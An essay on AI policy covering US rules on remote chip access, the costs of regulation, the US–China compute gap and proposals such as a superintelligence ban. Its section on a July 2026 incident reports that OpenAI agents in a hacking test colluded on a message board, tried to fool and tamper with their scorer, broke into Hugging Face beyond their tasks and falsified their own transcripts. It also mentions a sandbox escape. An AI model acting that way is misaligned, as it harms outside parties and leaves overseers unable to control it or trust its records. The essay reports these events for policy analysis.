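With Nvidia's newer B200, whose TPP is about 36,000, a customer would reach the threshold at around 330 chips. These are small numbers for the industry. If 760 H200s ran for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations. They would need more than five years to reach the 10^26 at which California's SB 53 applies. The threshold is therefore far too low to cover only frontier training. But a low threshold makes it harder for a Chinese developer to assemble a big cluster from many small rentals.

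The rule covers the advanced data-centre processors that already needed a licence for China, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to foreign machines that contain a covered American chip, however small the chip's share of the machine's value.

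Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt from the remote access control because the bureau considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can recommend videos and train chatbots, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does both.

### Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

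Another part of the rule now requires a licence to send the covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries. The bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that somebody may pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. The requirement applies whoever the customer is, so a supplier would need a licence to provide the chips to a Thai university for weather forecasting, even if no Chinese company was involved.

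Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without the licence that its Indonesian competitor needs. European cloud companies also need a licence, even those from countries that are trusted US allies. Whatever its security value, the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in four of the APEC economies where Washington is also promoting American AI.

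It doesn't exempt them from the remote access control, though. If Microsoft rented 1,000 H200s in Jakarta to a Chinese company, its supplier would need a licence for the same reason any other company's supplier would.

These countries' governments have a reason to help, because the bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Such countries could face import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. The bureau can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which makes it very difficult for them to buy American technology.

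### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor wants to buy 2,000 H200 chips. It plans to rent 1,000 to an AI developer in Hangzhou for training a language model, and the rest to Malaysian businesses.

The American supplier needs a licence for all 2,000 chips because they are going to a Malaysian company. It must also tell the bureau about the developer in Hangzhou. The 1,000 chips come to about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, so the Chinese customer is a second reason the supplier needs a licence. The bureau will review that part of the application case by case, so it could approve the rental, refuse it or attach conditions.

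Small changes to the plan produce different results:

| Change to the plan | Licence needed because of Malaysia? | Licence needed because of the Chinese customer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The developer rents 500 chips | Yes | No |
| It rents 500 at each of two linked sites | Yes | Yes |
| It rents all 1,000 through a subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| It uses all 1,000 only for shopping recommendations | Yes | No |
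| An American company owns the data centre | No, if the exporter reports | Yes |

The third row depends on what "linked" means. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as ones that share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Two separate sites with the same owner might not qualify, and a customer could perhaps train different parts of a project at each. The firm expects the threshold and how to add up sites to be important subjects in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

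If the Johor company had already been renting those 1,000 chips to Hangzhou before 19 November, it would not have to stop at once but would have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Without one, it could "face future export restrictions". The bureau also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster call contestable, about the legality of older rentals, so a company that relied on the 2009 position may not be entirely safe even if it now follows every step.

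The United States claims control over the chip wherever it goes, which is why an American agency can tell a Malaysian company whom to serve in Malaysia. Malaysia need not agree. But the company in Johor would probably comply whatever a Malaysian court thought of the rule, because AI chips age quickly and a data centre that can't buy the next generation from Nvidia will soon lose customers.

### Who wrote the rule, and when

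The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The Commerce Department seems to have wanted people to know that the rule was somebody else's work. The Treasury's role also means that Scott Bessent's department was tightening China's access to chips while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing.

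The bureau issued an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. Agencies often use this procedure in emergencies, Johnson notes, and the haste led to speculation about a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before. According to Stan, he had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson adds that some of the chips Megaspeed bought may have gone to China. These are suspicions and press reports, and neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia appears in the rule's summary. Any scandal may have affected the date, but it can hardly explain the contents, since the rule is 132 pages long and lawyers had been expecting one for months.

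The rule also removes some controls by formally cancelling most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Joe Biden's administration issued in January 2025. The Biden rule would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and for exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Trump's officials had already said in May 2025 that they would not enforce it. Exporters to Switzerland or India therefore face fewer restrictions than under Biden's plan, while exporters to Malaysia face a new paperwork requirement.

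### The H200

China can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but it can buy the older H200 under certain conditions. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow these sales, with the United States taking 25% of the proceeds. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

The January rule, published in the Federal Register, limits a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive at most 500,000. The exporter must also show that it isn't using factory capacity needed for American orders, and the Chinese buyer must check its own customers so that no prohibited party can use the chips remotely.

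An export licence doesn't guarantee a sale. In early 2026, Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy many H200s because it wants them to use Chinese chips where they can. The November rule doesn't list the January policy among its changes, so both apply.

Before November, a Chinese developer needed permission to have 1,000 H200s in Hangzhou but could rent the same number in Johor without permission. The government now reviews both cases individually, which the bureau calls "aligning" the treatment of remote access and physical shipments.

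For newer chips such as the B200, renting may even be easier than buying. Applications to send them to China still face a presumption of refusal, while the bureau promises case-by-case review for the data centres without singling out any chip. A reasonable argument for this difference is that the United States can later order a data centre in Malaysia to cut off a customer, but it can't get back a chip that has reached China. However, a customer that has rented chips for three months may already have trained and downloaded its model.

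### Whether the policy is inconsistent

Bloomberg and the Associated Press both contrasted Trump's remarks in Shenzhen with his restrictions on chips. Leaders or envoys from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand heard him oppose controls on AI on the same day his government began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to their countries.

Supporters answer that keeping technology from a rival is different from regulating an industry at home. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A government can refuse to sell fighter jets to an adversary without being hostile to its own aircraft makers. Trump could also point out that he was speaking about rules that would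 hold the technology back, and that the licence rule does not limit what an American laboratory may train or release in the United States.

This answer is mostly right about the purpose of the rule, but it leaves out whom the rule burdens. Nvidia loses sales, and the data centre in Johor has to investigate its customers and their owners and may have to turn some away. Malaysia had no say in the rule. At the Paris summit, Vance objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and an official in Kuala Lumpur could now make much the same complaint about Washington. If Trump said "globalist" in Shenzhen, his position is at least coherent, but difficult to defend to the other countries.

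The H200 policy further weakens the security argument. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, taking a quarter of the price doesn't make it safer. A defender could reasonably say that the H200 is old enough to sell and that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But that argument is as much about commercial strategy as security, and it implies that potential revenue can affect which chips are permitted.

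The bureau says it needs the rule because large amounts of computing power can produce models that help with "weapons of mass destruction", cyber-espionage and disinformation. A more serious difficulty is that the administration thinks this danger justifies requiring a licence when a Chinese company rents 760 chips, but relies on an accord without penalties for American laboratories, which train with hundreds of thousands.

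The usual reason for treating China more strictly is that its government might use a powerful model against the United States, whereas OpenAI presumably would not. That difference in intent justifies stricter treatment where the risk is a deliberate attack, but not where it is an accident or theft. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a spy who steals a model from a laboratory in California gets its capabilities without renting chips to train it. Those risks depend on how well American laboratories control their models, and for that the administration has chosen the accord, the weaker of its two instruments.

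## Would strict regulation stifle AI?

Trump told the APEC leaders that he would not let anyone "control and stifle" AI, but in the excerpts that IANS published he gave no evidence that regulation would stifle it. Regulation would do so only if it raised companies' costs or delayed their products, and this slowed progress that would have benefited people. Strict rules would be a mistake only if the lost progress were also worth more than the harm the rules prevent. Trump often adds that AI is a race, so a country that slows down will lose the lead to a rival, mainly China. There is good evidence that rules cost companies money, but much less evidence for the other steps in the argument.

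### Costs and delays

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on makers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They have to manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value.

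Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, reached a much higher figure in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He estimated that complying with the Act would cost €31 billion in total over five years, and up to €400,000 for a business with €10 million in turnover and one high-risk system. Most of the €400,000 is for setting up a quality management system, a company's written procedures for checking its own work. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's estimate replied that Mueller had used a worst case, a company with no such procedures.

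Both estimates are forecasts made before the law existed, and they differ mainly in what they assume companies already do. A bank that already documents its credit models for other regulators will pay fairly little, but a ten-person start-up with no written procedures could pay close to Mueller's figure.

Nobody can check the forecasts yet because most of the high-risk duties have not started. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed them. The main practical reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The Commission also presented the postponement as help for European competitiveness, so Trump would be partly right to cite it as proof that even Europe finds its rules too heavy. But duties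 that have never applied can't have stifled AI much, although some companies will have spent money preparing for them.

Other cases show delay more clearly. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks that spring. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment, comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks. A sudden ban can evidently do damage quickly, though people can soon evade it. But the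 drop was very brief, and both the Bard delay and the ChatGPT block came from privacy law, not from rules about dangerous AI.

Companies that build the most advanced models can easily afford compliance staff. Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on general-purpose models, with the strictest for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for these models and kept selling in Europe. Delay costs such companies more than compliance does, and poor safety can also cause delay. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). No regulator had ordered the pause. OpenAI stopped because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

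### Lessons from privacy law and drug approval

The best evidence on whether European technology rules slow innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Economists have studied it for years, and most have found real costs.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but they argue that nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so losing half of them also means losing some future successes.

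Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared European and American firms in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), using records from a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones. This is perhaps the most relevant result for AI, which depends on both data and computing.

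The law also helped the largest companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, followed more than 27,000 websites. The sites initially shared data with 15% fewer outside technology companies and tended to drop the smaller ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. This gives some support to Kratsios's argument at the UN that heavy regulation centralises power.

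This evidence is an imperfect guide to rules for advanced AI. The GDPR applies to almost any business with a customer list, whereas California's main AI safety duties apply to a handful of very large developers. A law that exempts start-ups can't drive them out in the same way, though it could discourage them from growing past the threshold. The comparison group is also flawed, because American firms with European customers have to follow the GDPR too. These studies mostly measure the law's harm to businesses and leave out the value of the privacy people gained. Some of the harm they count may also be no great loss, such as the closure of an app that depended on secretly collected data.

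Drug regulation is a closer comparison for proposals that would require government approval before a model's release. In 1962 the United States began requiring proof that a new drug works before anyone could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the change. Critics pointed out that the decline had started before the law and that other countries also had a decline, so the law caused only part of it. Still, requiring permission first seems more likely to slow an industry than requiring companies to publish a safety plan, and "strict regulation" could mean either.

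### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

These costs have to be weighed against the harm that rules might prevent. In the most thoroughly documented accident so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

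On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a bit of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible, which nobody had intended. Agents that couldn't solve theirs started to look for ways to cheat, and in doing so noticed signs of other agents, from which they were supposed to be isolated. One of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) has "thousands" of agents on the board, which is probably too high.)

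Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't use them, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that cheated. Instead, hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. From 11 July about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway.

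The scorer didn't run the check the agents expected. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented it, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. This matters for regulation because many rules depend on a company being able to find out afterwards what its models did.

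METR's account has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse around 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says that the report notes any removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but some things remained undisclosed, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

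### Which rules would have applied

Trump has called the Justice Department America's guardrail on AI, but federal prosecutors would have trouble with this case. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone accessed a computer intentionally, but the agents METR describes went beyond what anyone had asked them to do. Whether an agent's intention could count as its developer's is an open legal question.

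State law was not much clearer. California's SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to report the break-in, and New York's RAISE Act hadn't taken effect.

The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market, and at least one of the models involved was internal to OpenAI. The EU's code of practice, however, covers a model's whole life and asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI signed the code, so the EU might have had a right to hear about the attack fairly soon, depending on which of the models OpenAI had already released in Europe.

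But these rules would mostly have applied after the attack. To prevent it, a rule would have had to require OpenAI to prove before the test began that its agents were isolated, and to stop the test automatically if one reached an outside system. The internal controls that companies have promised under the White House accord could include a similar requirement. A mandatory version would be strict in the sense that companies could not skip it, but it would hardly delay research by more than a few days.

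Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR therefore wants independent investigations into the root causes of serious misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, investigators could run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the problem.

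OpenAI let METR in voluntarily, invited it back twice and gave it a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. METR writes that, while editing its report, it was aware that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. An investigator with a legal right of entry, like those who examine plane crashes, wouldn't have to worry about that. This is a good argument for a binding rule, and it has little to do with how fast AI develops.

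Whether a rule is worth its cost comes down to a fairly simple comparison. Suppose that it costs society C in lost or delayed benefits and lowers the probability of a disaster by p, and that the disaster would do damage H. The rule is worth having if

p × H > C

In an invented example, a licensing system that costs $50 billion in delayed benefits would have to cut the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point to break even, while a $1 million isolation check would have to cut the chance of a $10 million break-in by ten points. The isolation check is much easier to defend because one such accident has already happened and engineers know roughly how the check would work. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p for the catastrophe, and people who disagree about regulation often disagree mainly about that number.

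Companies also make this comparison differently from society. OpenAI would lose customers if it delayed a model, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A company that doesn't bear all of H will test too little, even if it is rational. This is also the standard economic argument for regulating pollution.

### The computing gap with China

Trump's race argument would matter less if the United States were so far ahead that it could slow down and still lead. A November 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI seems to suggest that it is. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

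Cottier and Bye started from satellite photographs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power a building can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, and three of them seemed to be running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Because the 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, the whole site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

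Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028, and they blame American export controls for the weakness of Huawei's chips. They also searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing one site with another says little about two countries, however. China's companies can spread their work over many data centres, and they also use chips that would never show up in a photograph of Inner Mongolia:

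- Rented chips abroad: about 1 million H100s' worth in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post. That is about twelve Horingers, or nearly one Colossus 2. The November chip rule is an attempt to restrict this.
- Smuggled chips: between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power.

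Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power built since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the Hoover Institution's Dan Wang also puts the American advantage at about seven times. This national lead is large, but about half of what comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 suggests.

The lead in models is much shorter. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Wang puts it at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index declared in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead, Business Today (2026) reported. This conflicts less with Epoch AI's finding than it seems to, because a model can be a few percent better on a test and still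 have come out months earlier.

How much regulation would reduce the United States' seven-month lead depends on the kind of rule. If China kept its current pace and every American model had to spend three months in testing before release, the lead in released models would shrink to four months and stay there, because each new model would face the same delay. If a rule instead made American development 20% slower, the lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month and disappear in just under three years. A mandatory seven-month halt would eliminate the whole lead. These estimates don't account for Chinese developers learning from American models, so slowing American development may also slow China's.

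Computing power makes delay less harmful to the United States than these sums suggest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. During a pause, American companies would keep their chips and could buy more. As AI systems take over more of the research, progress depends more on chips, so a country with nine times as many could speed up again quickly. Parrack concludes that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall.

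Parrack discusses three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its chips while American companies can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling is a serious worry because if five American companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally and refused to cooperate, each would have less than twice as much computing power as a unified Chinese project. With Epoch AI's ratio, each would have only about 1.4 times as much.

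So the 7% estimate is a reasonable answer to the claim that the United States can't spare a few weeks for safety tests, but it doesn't show that the country could safely stop for a year. It also doesn't address the danger that users move to Chinese models, because the best models that anyone can download have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January, according to a separate Epoch AI comparison.

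### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have made the strictest proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. In March, Sanders had already planned a bill to block new data centres until Congress regulated AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026).

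The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, as the researchers define it, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements on a ban. People who break the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

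The effect of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but Roll Call and Associated Press reports on the unveiled bill have only "exceeds". If the definition includes "match", the bill might ban products that millions of people use at work, because prosecutors could argue that some current models already match people at a broad range of tasks.

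The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to deceive humans. OpenAI's agents were already faking their transcripts in July. Read literally, this ban would probably cover most of today's leading models, whichever definition of superintelligence Congress chose. Trump's word "stifle" therefore fits this bill better than any other proposal for stricter rules, though Casar says it would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs.

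It would also have done the most to address the break-in at Hugging Face. The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Some people in the industry support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or disastrously and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

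Others who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They have a point, because the bill sets no deadline for the new department to finish its rules, and the pause could outlast a seven-month lead. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless it passes first.

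### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control to get it. They share Sanders's fear of losing control but disagree with him about whether a ban has to be permanent.

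They would measure progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A language model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. For a text of N pieces, where the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that really came next,

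perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing at random among ten options. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5. Lower scores mean better predictions, and OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity is attractive because laboratories can calculate it easily and without arguing over what counts as intelligence. But the score depends on the text they choose and on how a model splits words into pieces, so they would have to agree on both. A company could lower its score by training on the test text, or stay above a limit by making its model slightly worse at prediction. A model can also become far more useful, or more dangerous, without getting better at predicting text if its developer trains it to use tools or uses more computation for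 each answer.

Another gap is that perplexity describes a single model, while the agents in the July attack were dangerous partly because so many of them were working together. Altman and Brockman do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is much closer to what went wrong. Constantin notes that they don't say where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't.

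An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break American antitrust law, which exists largely to prevent such agreements, so the government would probably have to approve it or write it into law. Smaller companies might suspect that the leaders want to limit competition while they are ahead, and the GDPR's effect on concentration makes that suspicion reasonable. But smaller rivals would be the last to reach a limit on the most capable models, so a wish to protect its position doesn't easily explain why a leading company would propose one for its own.

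### What Americans tell pollsters

In polls, most Americans favour rules for AI even if they slow its development. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%, and 79% of Republicans chose that option.

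The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits, polled 2,000 adults that autumn, and 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Combining these answers makes opposition look more uniform than it is, because Altman could choose the first and Sanders the second.

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in March 2026, 57% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The question was about AI in general and didn't mention regulation. Voters who worry about losing a job to AI would be counted with those who worry about extinction, though the two groups might want different laws.

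The three polls came before the attack on Hugging Face, which probably hasn't eased public concern about AI. They are weaker evidence of support for particular rules. Gallup asked about slower development without mentioning possible consequences, such as a later medical treatment or a Chinese lead, and people tend to support safety when a poll leaves out the downsides. Still, Trump describes the trade-off as one between strong rules and fast development, and his position on it is unpopular, including with many Republican voters.
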